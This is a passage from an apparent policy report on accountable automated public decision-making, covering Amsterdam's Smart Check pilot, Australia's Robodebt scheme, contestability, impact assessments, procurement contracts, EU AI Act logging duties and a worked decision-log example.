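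Amsterdam let the council advise on whether to use the model at all, but acted only on its advice about how to build it. In its own account, the city says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, although the participants had asked for the project to end. The elected city council had even less influence early on, and its members learned of the pilot only in the month when officials had planned to start it.

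Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to challenge decisions from outside the official process as well as take part in it. This requires that people can organise, that power is divided between several bodies, and that information comes from independent sources. Amsterdam partly met these conditions. Benefit recipients had their own associations, an outside researcher recommended ending the project, and the alderman answered to elected councillors. Explaining the decision to stop, the alderman said that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with enormous bias. The prospect of public criticism therefore seems to have had an effect that the earlier advice did not, though the pilot results had also given the city new information.

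Participation may also have more effect if it starts earlier. *The urban right to AI* (2026) compares eight participatory projects, warns of co-option and therefore recommends involving people when a city commissions and buys a system, not only when it collects feedback afterwards. The city had been working on Smart Check for about two years by the time the Participation Council heard about it. Organisers should also be clear about what they are asking for. IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich that studied a participatory process in Amsterdam, considers clear and transparent objectives essential for participants to know what to expect.

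A veto would shift power to participants more decisively, but benefit recipients do not represent all the residents who pay for benefits and elect the council, even though they know best what an investigation does to people. A duty to answer their objections publicly before spending more money would leave the final decision with elected members and make it harder for officials to treat a call to stop as a list of corrections.

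### The same words with different meanings

Lawyers and designers who try to combine their methods soon find that they use the same words differently. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped prepare the EU's rules. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into groups they chose themselves. They then discussed a fraud model that the French family benefits agency uses on 13 million households, and advised both the agency and a fictional benefit recipient whom the model had flagged.

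Everyone in the study valued explanation, but researchers on explainable AI usually mean a description of how a model works, whereas lawyers mean the kind of legal reasons that Olsen and colleagues describe. In Ms A's case, a descriptive explanation would be that her recorded income raised the score to 0.64. A normative explanation would cover why the city may withhold money because of a mismatch with the register, and who is responsible for that choice. If the city's contract required only an "explainable" model, the supplier could provide a descriptive explanation when the city's lawyers expected a normative one.

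Contesting a decision also meant different things. Most of the experts knew about appeals and court cases, and one preferred the word "redress". Few knew the design research on contestability, which covers mediation, ombudspersons and changes to the system itself. The experts also distinguished an individual who disputes one result from a group that disputes a pattern of results. Designers can confuse their own terms too. Schmude and colleagues note that workshop participants designing ways to contest a system often proposed features that explained it instead.

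*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability much more narrowly than Alfrink does, as giving decision subjects information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By that definition, the city could make its decision contestable by sending Ms A both income figures, even if nobody read her reply. Under Alfrink's definition, the city would also have to respond to it.

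Contesting a decision differs from what computer scientists call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that people who seek recourse accept the decision as correct and want to know how to get a better one, while people who contest it think it is wrong. A system built for recourse might advise Ms A to raise her income by €360 a month, but she already earns that money and needs a way to say that the city's figure is false.

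The experts also described a problem that better explanations and appeals cannot fix. One said the flagged French recipient "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that counted against people like her and that she could hardly change. Several thought individual complaints would achieve little until the underlying policy changed. With 14 participants, all recruited in Europe, the study cannot show how common these views are, but it identifies misunderstandings that a project team can look for.

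### The two approaches side by side

The rule-of-law approach of Nemitz and Hildebrandt and the human-computer interaction approach differ on five points that matter to a designer.

| | Rule of law | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the designer answers to | Legislatures, regulators and courts | People who use the system or are subject to its decisions |
| Where standards come from | Fundamental rights, statutes and the technical standards that fill them in | Observation, experiments, workshops and design guidelines |
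| When it acts | Mostly before release and after a complaint | From the first sketch through repeated tests and revisions |
| What counts as proof of success | The system and the decision meet legal requirements | People can understand, use and challenge the system when they try |
| How it typically fails | Compliance on paper | A pleasant interface with no enforceable right |

Designers also answer to whoever commissions their work. A designer may want to serve Ms A, but the city pays for the system and can reject a design that makes objecting easy. Some of the experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed feared that an agency with good channels for complaints would receive more than it could handle. A legal duty to provide such channels protects the designer, because the city cannot drop them to save money. One expert similarly said that the legal side is useful for telling developers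 they may be unable to sell a system if they ignore such duties.

Legal standards also apply to people who did not take part in a workshop, and they remain in force after a project ends. But legislators may assume that a safeguard works without seeing anyone use it. Experts in the charging-station study made a similar mistake when they expected drivers to act on explanations, and most did not. Studies like this can test such assumptions, though a finding from a few dozen volunteers may not hold for an entire population.

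The two approaches differ less in timing than they appear to. The AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after release, and human-computer interaction researchers also want continuous revision. But their projects often end with a prototype, and someone else has to maintain whatever the city builds from it.

Neither approach has much proof that its designs help people when a public body wrongly decides against them. Hildebrandt's project built no applications, and Alfrink's framework remains largely untested in working systems. People's trust in a system is weak evidence that it helps them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly. A lawyer could reply that the right is still worth having because it exists to correct errors. A better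 measure than trust would be how many applicants whose payments were wrongly held get their money, and how long they wait.

Smart Check illustrates how a system's paperwork can look better than the system. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists data-protection and human-rights assessments and describes three officials who deal with a flagged application in turn. These serious precautions may have prevented harm during the pilot. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had ended the project nearly two years earlier because it could not rule out discrimination.

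The charging stations show the opposite failure. Drivers got a carefully designed screen, but they could not change the result, and no organization had to answer them.

### What each approach would build for Ms A

Designers who started from the rule of law would first ask what entitles the city to hold a payment because of a score. If a statute allowed it, they would have the city council or another competent body set the threshold, and would record the reasons. Ms A would receive a formal decision stating that a model had played a part, with both income figures, the rule, the deadline for objecting and the authority that hears objections. The city would keep the score, the model version and the register entry as they stood on that day. If the city rejected her objection, she could use these records in court.

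All of this could be in place and still fail her. The two figures might appear on the third page of a letter written for lawyers, and she might miss the deadline because she thought the letter was about someone else's fraud.

A human-computer interaction team would begin by talking to applicants whose payments the city had held and to the officials who handled them. It might find that most people can spot a wrong income at once if they see it next to the right one. The team would build a simple page that showed €1,150 from the register beside the €1,510 that Ms A declared, with a button to report an error and a way to send a payslip. The official would see the same two figures and could release the payment. Before the city adopted the page, the team would test it with people with different levels of education and language skills, including some who had only a phone. It would count how many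 found the error and finished the report, and revise the page where people got stuck.

This page could also fail Ms A. If no rule required the city to read her report within a fixed time, the report could sit in a queue while her rent fell due. The city could remove the button the next year to save staff, and she would have no claim to get it back.

A combined design would pair the page with a legal deadline, perhaps five working days, after which the city would have to release the money or give reasons Ms A could challenge in court. It would also send her correction to the office that keeps the register. EU data-protection law already gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected, but Ms A could hardly use that right without knowing which office held the entry.

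### Where the approaches complement each other and where they conflict

The combined design works because the law gives people a claim that remains valid when management changes, and user tests show whether they can actually make that claim. A judgment for one applicant does not change the software, but Alfrink's proposal to treat appeals and corrections as signs of faults also gives the city a routine for changing it. If 60 of the 450 wrongly held applicants reported errors from the same register, the city could stop relying on that register before a court ordered it to.

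However, the approaches conflict over flexibility. One idea that Schmude and colleagues take from design research is to give people room to negotiate a decision with the officials who operate a system. This can help someone whose circumstances the form does not cover. But it also favours people who argue well or have time to insist, and the law requires the city to treat like cases alike. The city could resolve this by letting people negotiate freely about the facts, such as which document proves an income, but applying the same rule to everyone once the facts are clear.

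They also conflict over how much to show people. Tests will usually favour a short page with the two income figures and little else, while a court may need the model version, the instructions to officials and the reason for the threshold. The city can meet both needs by keeping the full record and showing Ms A a summary that leads to it. It then has to make sure the summary and the record agree, or she will prepare her case around reasons the city did not use.

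The hardest conflict to resolve is over when a dispute ends. For COHUBICOL, an independent court must end it, whereas Alfrink treats every settlement as provisional. Ms A needs a final answer, as does a city planning its budget. But a threshold or a choice of data can become unfair as wages, rents and registers change. The city could therefore make individual decisions final once the time for appeal has passed, but reopen the system's design at fixed intervals and whenever complaints reveal a pattern. It would still have to decide what to do about earlier applicants if a review found that the model had been wrong about them.

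## Deciding what to automate and choosing the kind of system

Before a city writes software or looks for a supplier, it has to find out whether the law lets a computer take the decision. In Australia, legislation must expressly authorise a system to make an administrative decision itself, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which helps officials prepare bills. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) explains that Dutch authorities may use algorithms at their own discretion unless a statute provides otherwise, and that parliament has sometimes created a legal basis only after an algorithm was in use. General principles, such as the duties to take care and to give reasons, still apply.

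The city also has to decide which steps to automate. The Australian drafters distinguish decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. A computer can compare Ms A's two income figures, but deciding whether the difference justifies withholding her money takes judgement, and a fixed threshold may stop officials from considering her case on its merits. If parliament lets the computer decide, the drafters expect the statute to name an office-holder, usually a minister or the head of the agency, who is responsible for every result. But an agency might avoid needing parliament's express authority by having an official click to confirm each result, even if the official never opened the file.

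### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that help came when they needed it. A royal commission later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the calculation worked:

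1. The Department of Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each person, often as a single total for the financial year.
2. A computer compared this total with the income the person had declared, and the department told the person to explain any difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, the computer usually divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
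4. Wherever this average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the computer recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, 26,000 in total, and then loses the job. They claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly declare no income. If the employer reported the whole year as the period of work, the computer divided 26,000 by 26 and treated the person as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight.

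Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. The person has no income while on the benefit, so they should get the full 500 dollars. But the computer assumes an income of 1,000 dollars, which would entitle them to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in all, although the person owes nothing. It also underestimates their income during the months of work, but this does not reduce the debt because they claim no benefit then.

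Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few benefit recipients do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission and reported on Austaxpolicy that about 5 per cent of unemployment-benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year, and below 3 per cent of young people on benefits did. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit, much like the person in the calculation. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

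The department had compared tax data with declarations for years, but officers used to treat a difference as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. After September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76 per cent of the people in the online scheme.

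In 2021, the Federal Court declared such debts invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million.

Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and approved a settlement of about 112 million dollars. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further settlement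 of up to 548.5 million dollars. According to The New Daily (2026), Robodebt has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars.

### When code changes the law

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) described this danger seven years before Robodebt began. Under American administrative law, an agency that makes a rule for many people normally has to let the public take part, and an agency that decides one person's case has to give notice and a hearing. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide cases at once, without either protection. Programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, often without intending to, and so become rule-makers like the designers in Almada's account. Citizens cannot see or debate these changes.

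Officials can also change policy to suit the software. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal-services worker who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. Calo and Citron later argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that agencies owe their authority to their expertise and ability to adapt, and should adopt only tools that strengthen the case for that authority.

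Robodebt had the effect Citron describes, because income averaging replaced a statutory test without a vote in parliament. But it had a different cause, which better programmers could not have prevented. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

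Agencies therefore need one safeguard against mistakes in translating law into code and another against deliberate departures from the law. To catch mistakes, lawyers can link each coded rule to the provision it applies and work out by hand the correct result for difficult cases, such as someone who worked for only half the year. Programmers then run those cases through the system before it goes into use. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, covers multidisciplinary teams and the approval of coded rules in a guide to automated decisions.

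Deliberate departures should be disclosed to people who can stop the project. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether the law has to change and include any legal advice on that point. It also wanted agencies to publish their coded rules so that independent experts can examine them. An expert who saw an instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have compared it with the fortnightly test in the Act.

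Australia has been slow to act on these lessons. The mandatory framework that the commission had proposed still did not exist when Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reached parliament in September. The government had given the attorney-general the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. UTS (2026) warned that a bill on disability support would let computers make even discretionary decisions. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes how officials also spread earnings across benefit fortnights in reviews outside Robodebt, where the law did not permit it.

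### What each kind of system lets an overseer check

Robodebt was a fixed-rule system, the easiest kind to inspect. The royal commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system consistently applied the same unlawful rule, and people outside the government could not check it because their debt notices did not explain the calculation.

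*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by what they let officials, citizens and auditors do. The table covers four of its five classes. The fifth, AI agents that carry out a series of actions, raises separate tracing problems.

| Kind of system | Where its rules come from | What an overseer can check | Main difficulty |
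|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | People write them | Each rule against the statute, and each result by repeating the calculation | Thousands of rules may interact in ways nobody can follow |
| Interpretable statistical model | A procedure learns them from past cases, in a form experts can read | Which facts count, and by how much | The model may repeat past unfairness |
| Opaque learned model | A procedure learns them, in a form too complex to read | How results change with different inputs, and how often the model errs for each group | Explanations of single results are approximate |
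| Language model | A supplier trains it for general use, and the city adapts it | Its answers to test cases, but seldom its training data | Its stated reasons may not match how it produced the answer |

Suppose the city's model were a logistic regression, a common interpretable method. The model adds up weighted facts to get a total, z, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Ms A's other facts might contribute −0.80 to z, and each euro of difference between her declared and registered incomes might add 0.0038. She would then score 0.31 if the two incomes matched (z = −0.80) and 0.64 if they differed by €360 (z ≈ 0.57).

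With these weights, an expert could work out that the city would hold payment for someone like Ms A once the difference reached roughly €320, and could ask why this difference counts so much without waiting for a complaint. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score the risk of child abuse or neglect, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that auditors can inspect its weights in the same way.

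With an opaque model, such as a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, the expert would have to rely on test applications like those described earlier. The expert might then miss an effect on, say, large families with two jobs, unless they thought to test for it.

But even a normally readable model, such as a regression, may be too complicated for an expert to understand if it has thousands of variables. A simple fixed rule can also discriminate if it counts maternity leave as a long period of unemployment. Amsterdam chose an interpretable method for Smart Check, which made the model easier to examine but did not prevent bias in the pilot.

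### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Opaque models have a clear advantage with images and other material that can't be reduced to a simple list of facts. An authority that needs to recognise damage in photographs would lose a lot of accuracy by insisting on a readable formula. A housing-benefit application, by contrast, contains a limited number of facts. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data of this kind, once developers have prepared it properly.

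Rystrøm and colleagues are less optimistic and consider some trade-off between flexibility and interpretability unavoidable. They warn that a simple model may fit the majority well enough to be accurate on average while neglecting minorities or unusual cases. They do not measure how large this loss would be in a benefits office. Research on other systems may not answer that question either, since 41 per cent of the 91 papers they examined drew broader conclusions than the systems studied could support.

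The city could measure the difference itself by training both kinds of model on the same past applications, then having each select 1,500 to hold from a separate test set. If the interpretable model found 1,050 errors and the opaque one found 1,080, choosing the interpretable model would mean missing 30 more errors and wrongly holding 30 more payments. Elected members could then judge whether being able to read the model justified those additional mistakes. The comparison should also show whose payments were wrongly held, because equal totals can hide a worse result for one group.

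The city should also include a fixed rule in the test, such as checking every application where the two incomes differ by more than €300. The rule would also have selected Ms A's application, and the city could have explained why in one sentence. If the rule found nearly as many errors as the models, the city would have little reason to buy either model.

### Legal limits on systems nobody can trace

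Some laws limit which systems a designer can choose. Article 1.9(6) of the Dutch Data Processing by Partnerships Act prohibits algorithms, particularly self-learning ones, whose outcomes cannot be traced and verified. The ban applies to designated partnerships that share data, such as regional centres against organised crime, so it would not cover a benefits office acting alone. How strict it is depends on how courts interpret "traceable". For example, an engineer can rerun a stored random forest and get the same score without being able to explain why the score was high.

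The same Act requires partnerships to explain their patterns and indicators to the public and to have a person check that each result was produced with care. They must also correct errors in source files and report them to the organisation that supplied the data.

Government guidelines for Dutch authorities in general advise against algorithms that are too complex to explain reasonably. Verboeket and van den Brink point out that authorities may depart from the guidelines if they give reasons.

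In a June 2018 decision on a data protection law, the French Constitutional Council ruled that the constitution bars an authority from basing an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them.

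The ruling does not ban machine learning. If the city's developers retrain the model once a year and officials test and approve the new version, the model is not revising its rules on its own. If it adjusted its weights after every application, the city could not rely on it alone. Even with a model that never changes, the city could breach its duty to explain if nobody working for the city understood the model.

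### What impact assessments ask

The city should bring these choices together in an impact assessment before it commits money to a system. Nemitz wanted such assessments at three levels, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry one out for most of the high-risk systems in Annex III that they deploy. The table shows what a deployer has to describe, with answers the city might give.

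| Subject | A useful answer from the city |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The score decides whether payment stops before an official reads the file |
| How long and how often it will use it | For two years, on 20,000 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, their families, and people with frequent changes of job |
| The specific risks of harm | Rent arrears and eviction after a wrong hold |
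| Human oversight | An official compares the income figures before any hold |
| What happens if harm occurs | A named manager releases payments, and applicants have a complaints route |

The city would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one the provider carried out. This saves work, but the provider is unlikely to know how quickly local landlords evict tenants.

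Article 27 mainly requires descriptions. The Dutch human rights and algorithms impact assessment (IAMA) deals more directly with whether the project should go ahead. Its first three parts cover why an authority wants the algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how staff will act on the output. In the fourth part, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, whether specific legislation applies and how serious the interference is. The team must then consider the algorithm's aim, whether the algorithm would achieve it, whether a less harmful method would do, and whether the aim justifies the remaining harm. For the city, one less harmful method would be to ask applicants about a mismatch before stopping any payment.

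Canada's federal government turns the answers into a score. Departments answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision's effects, and earn separate points for precautions such as consultation. If they earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The final score places the system on one of four levels, each with its own duties. For example, a system with 55 per cent of the possible risk points belongs on level three, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction would lower its score to about 47 per cent and move it to level two, where the computer may decide. Scoring makes the outcome harder to ignore, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate their precautions.

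The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that government bodies had carried out no impact assessment for most of the 433 AI systems they reported, including a third of the high-risk ones. Only 120 of the 433 were in regular use, so some of the others may have been early experiments. When the bodies did assess a system, they did so in different ways. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the Dutch Council of State has hinted that a missing assessment could count against an authority in court.

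A completed assessment form can also contain false answers. Robodebt's cabinet proposal addressed whether the scheme needed legislation, but the answer was false. An assessor should therefore attach evidence such as legal advice and test results, and someone outside the project should be able to reject the assessment.

### What to put in the contract

Local authorities in particular often lack the expertise to build their own systems. If the city buys its system, many of these checks depend on what the supplier has agreed to provide. Under Dutch law, the city remains responsible for the decisions even if a company built the software. A supplier's intellectual property rights can block access to information about how a decision was made, as happened to the applicant in Australia who could not find out how a system had calculated a rental subsidy.

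Amsterdam has published model clauses that other Dutch municipalities can use in their contracts. The clauses distinguish between an account of the choices and data behind a system, technical information for auditors, and explanations for the people affected. This helps in negotiations because a supplier may reasonably refuse to publish its source code but still let an auditor inspect it in confidence.

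The city should secure access to the decision logs first. The AI Act requires deployers to keep only the automatic logs they control, so a city whose supplier stores the logs might have none to give a court. The contract should give the city a complete copy in a format it can read without the supplier's software, and let it keep that copy after the contract ends. The supplier should also deliver documentation of each model version's training data, inputs, test results and any known weaknesses.

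A separate contract clause should allow the city, its auditors and court-appointed experts to test the system with invented applications without asking the supplier's permission each time. The supplier should announce every new version early enough for the city to test and approve it, and should keep old versions working. Without them, an expert might be unable to reproduce Ms A's score two years later. Only the city should be able to set the threshold, so that a software update cannot change it unnoticed.

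The city should ask for all this before it chooses a supplier, while companies are still competing for the contract. A small city may have little bargaining power alone, but several cities that use the same clauses can make them standard. Some access may still be impossible, since a company that builds a benefits assistant on another firm's language model cannot hand over training data it has never seen. The city needs to know this before it decides what the assistant may do.

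## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A contract can give the city access to its supplier's records, but somebody first has to decide what to record. Each entry in the decision log covers one case. The system dossier covers the whole system, including its purpose, design choices, tests, versions and monitoring. Ms A's log entry would show that the city applied a threshold of 0.60, and the dossier would show who chose that number and why.

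### What to record at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps, starting well before anyone trains a model. At each step, the people responsible should ask who may later have to account for it and to whom, then keep the records that account would require.

| Stage | Steps | What to record | In the benefit example |
|---|---|---|---|
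| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aims, legal basis, minutes, consultants' reports, risks found and what changed as a result, tender documents and contracts | Why the city scores applications instead of simply asking about mismatches |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data, how developers cleaned and labelled it, methods they tried and discarded, settings, test results | What officials counted as an error in the past applications |
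| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training and instructions, inputs, outputs, versions, times, what staff did, what followed | The register's figure, the score, the official's action and the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found, what the city repaired, and what it released to whom | The audit office's findings and the file the city sent to the court |

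An explanation of the model covers very little of this. Even a perfect explanation of Ms A's score would show only that the €360 difference between her two incomes pushed it above the threshold. She would still not know where the register got its figure, or whether an official looked at her file before confirming the hold. One cause of such gaps is what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system don't think to record its organisational side. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that researchers' attention to explaining models makes this worse.

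Building a model involves more human choices than outsiders might expect. Developers often have the model predict a stand-in for what they want to know, as when a university uses grades to measure a student's success. The city's model predicts which applications officials would mark as wrong, so it also learns their mistakes. A reviewer can consider this only if the developers recorded how the officials marked the old cases.

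Developers also choose what fairness means, and councillors can't debate that choice if nobody wrote it down. Critics said an American model for predicting reoffending was racially biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. When groups have different overall reoffending rates, no realistic model can be fair in both senses. The city would face the same choice if errors were more common in some groups of applicants than in others. It could make sure that the same share of correct applications was wrongly held in each group, or that the same share of holds was justified in each group.

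Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of how the system is actually used, because daily practice often departs from the manual. If the city's manual tells officials to compare the two income figures before confirming a hold, the log should record whether the official opened the page that contains them.

The framework does not prescribe particular fields or technology, and Cobbe and colleagues note that recording everything would take vast storage. The city still has to decide what a reviewer would need.

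### Caputo's dossier, and updates that need new procedure

Caputo would make much of this record compulsory. American agencies would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for every new AI system that they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover at least nine subjects:

- what the system is for, whether it advises or decides, and whether officials ever depart from its output
- where its data come from, with any known gaps
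- how well it performs, including for different groups
- how it fails when testers try to break it, and why the agency uses it despite any weakness they could not repair
- how the agency will notice if performance declines
- what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable such explanations are
- every change to the model, its data or the processing around it, with the reason
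- which officials are responsible and who may authorise changes
- what the supplier's contract allows, and what information the supplier withholds

A system that recommends refusing a disability benefit would need a much fuller dossier than one that sorts mail. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file an American court uses to review an agency's action. Someone challenging a decision could then argue that the agency had tested the system inadequately or ignored a known fault. Courts would review an agency more leniently if it had passed an independent audit, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit".

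The dossier's change log would record every update, but only some updates would require new legal procedure. Caputo calls an update material if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned, and suggests four things to examine:

- whether approval rates or the distribution of results change
- whether different facts now drive the output
- whether the change affects some groups differently
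- whether the agency has replaced the type of model, instead of retraining the old one

Agencies would set numerical limits for changes in outcomes in advance.

The city could apply this test by running the old and new versions on the same 20,000 stored applications. Suppose each version holds 1,500 payments, but only 1,100 of them are the same. If the city compared only the totals, it would miss that the new version would release 400 payments that the old one held and hold 400 that the old one released.

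After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. This is less work than the full American rulemaking procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. But if an update alters the standard the system applies, Caputo treats it as an amendment to the rule and would require the full procedure.

*Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) is an obstacle in American law. The Supreme Court held that judges may not demand more public comment than the statute on agency procedure requires when an agency changes its interpretive rules, which set out how it reads the law. Caputo replies that a material update has amended the rule in fact, so the existing procedure for amendments already applies. This reply works well for rules that the agency had to adopt with public comment, but it is weaker for interpretive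 guidance, which an agency may normally adopt and change without public comment.

An agency could also avoid the trigger by updating in small steps. If the limit were a 5 per cent rise in holds and each of five updates raised them by 4 per cent, no single update would exceed the limit, but holds would grow from 1,500 to about 1,825 a year. The city can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one it announced publicly, not just with the previous one.

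The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, with no opportunity for public comment, if a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications, and for most Annex III uses the provider carries out the new assessment itself.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. An event might be a new score, a failed request to the income register or the installation of a new model version. The system must be able to record events that help to identify when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, that support the provider's monitoring after release, and that let the deployer monitor the system in operation, according to the text reproduced in the law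 firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

All three purposes concern how the system behaves, as expected in a law modelled on product safety. None is to reconstruct a decision for the person affected or for a court. The Act also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A lawyer for Ms A could argue that a system used to withhold people's money therefore needs records of each case, though the Act does not explicitly require them.

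The Act specifies the minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A benefits office could sensibly borrow the biometric list, since it covers both the source of the data and the people who checked the result.

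Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so a court might receive a complete description of the city's model but no record of how it processed Ms A's application.

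Six months is far too short for many disputes. Robodebt began in 2015, and the Australian government did not admit that it was unlawful until 2019. The city therefore needs a retention period based on its own appeal deadlines. It also needs rules on who may read the logs and how to protect them from alteration, because these three articles do not provide them.

Technical standards should eventually fill some of these gaps. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 will set common requirements for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment by national standards bodies. Neither text was final. The European standard connects the technical basis in the international one to the AI Act, so that compliance can create a presumption of conformity.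 DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, dates the international standard to 2026 but lists the German version as a final draft. An older catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the European publication date.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), links the events a system should log to the three purposes in Article 12. It also covers log storage, retention, protection and privacy, and has a section on reassessing over time which events to log. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A city that only uses a system would have to write the log fields it wants into its contract, and can't assume that the final standard will match the draft.

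### Ms A's log entry

The following entry, with invented details, contains enough to reconstruct the decision about Ms A. A system built on a language model would need further fields, such as prompts and tool calls.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | HB-07312 |
| Time of scoring | 9 March 2026, 02:14 |
| Declared income | €1,510 a month; application form, received 6 March 2026 |
| Registered income | €1,150 a month; income register, retrieved 9 March 2026, 02:13; register entry last changed 12 January 2026 |
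| Other inputs | Rent €640, household of two, and the remaining facts the model uses, each with its source |
| Model | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Threshold | 0.60; settings file 14, approved 4 December 2025 |
| Score | 0.64 |
| Proposed result | Hold payment |
| Official | Staff number 27; opened the case at 09:02:10, confirmed at 09:02:50; did not open the income page |
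| Outcome | Payment held; letter sent 10 March 2026 |

Two years later, a court-appointed expert could take version 3.2 from the archive and use the fingerprint to check that it is the right file. Running it on the recorded inputs gives 0.64, the score in the log. When the expert replaces €1,150 with €1,510, the score falls to 0.31, so the registered income decided the result.

Next, the expert asks the register office about the change on 12 January. The office finds the employer's report, which gives €1,510, and sees that a clerk swapped two digits. The log also shows that the city's official confirmed the hold after 40 seconds without opening the page that showed the two figures side by side. The model applied its formula correctly, but the figure from the register was wrong and the official's check didn't catch it. The court can now question the register office about the error and the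 official about the check.

This works only because the log contains the figure itself. If the supplier had stored a link to the register instead, to save space, the link would have led to €1,510 once the register office had corrected the mistake. The expert would then have calculated a score of 0.31 and been unable to explain the hold. For the same reason, staff should never edit an entry. When Ms A objects or the city releases her money, the system should add a new entry that refers to the old one.

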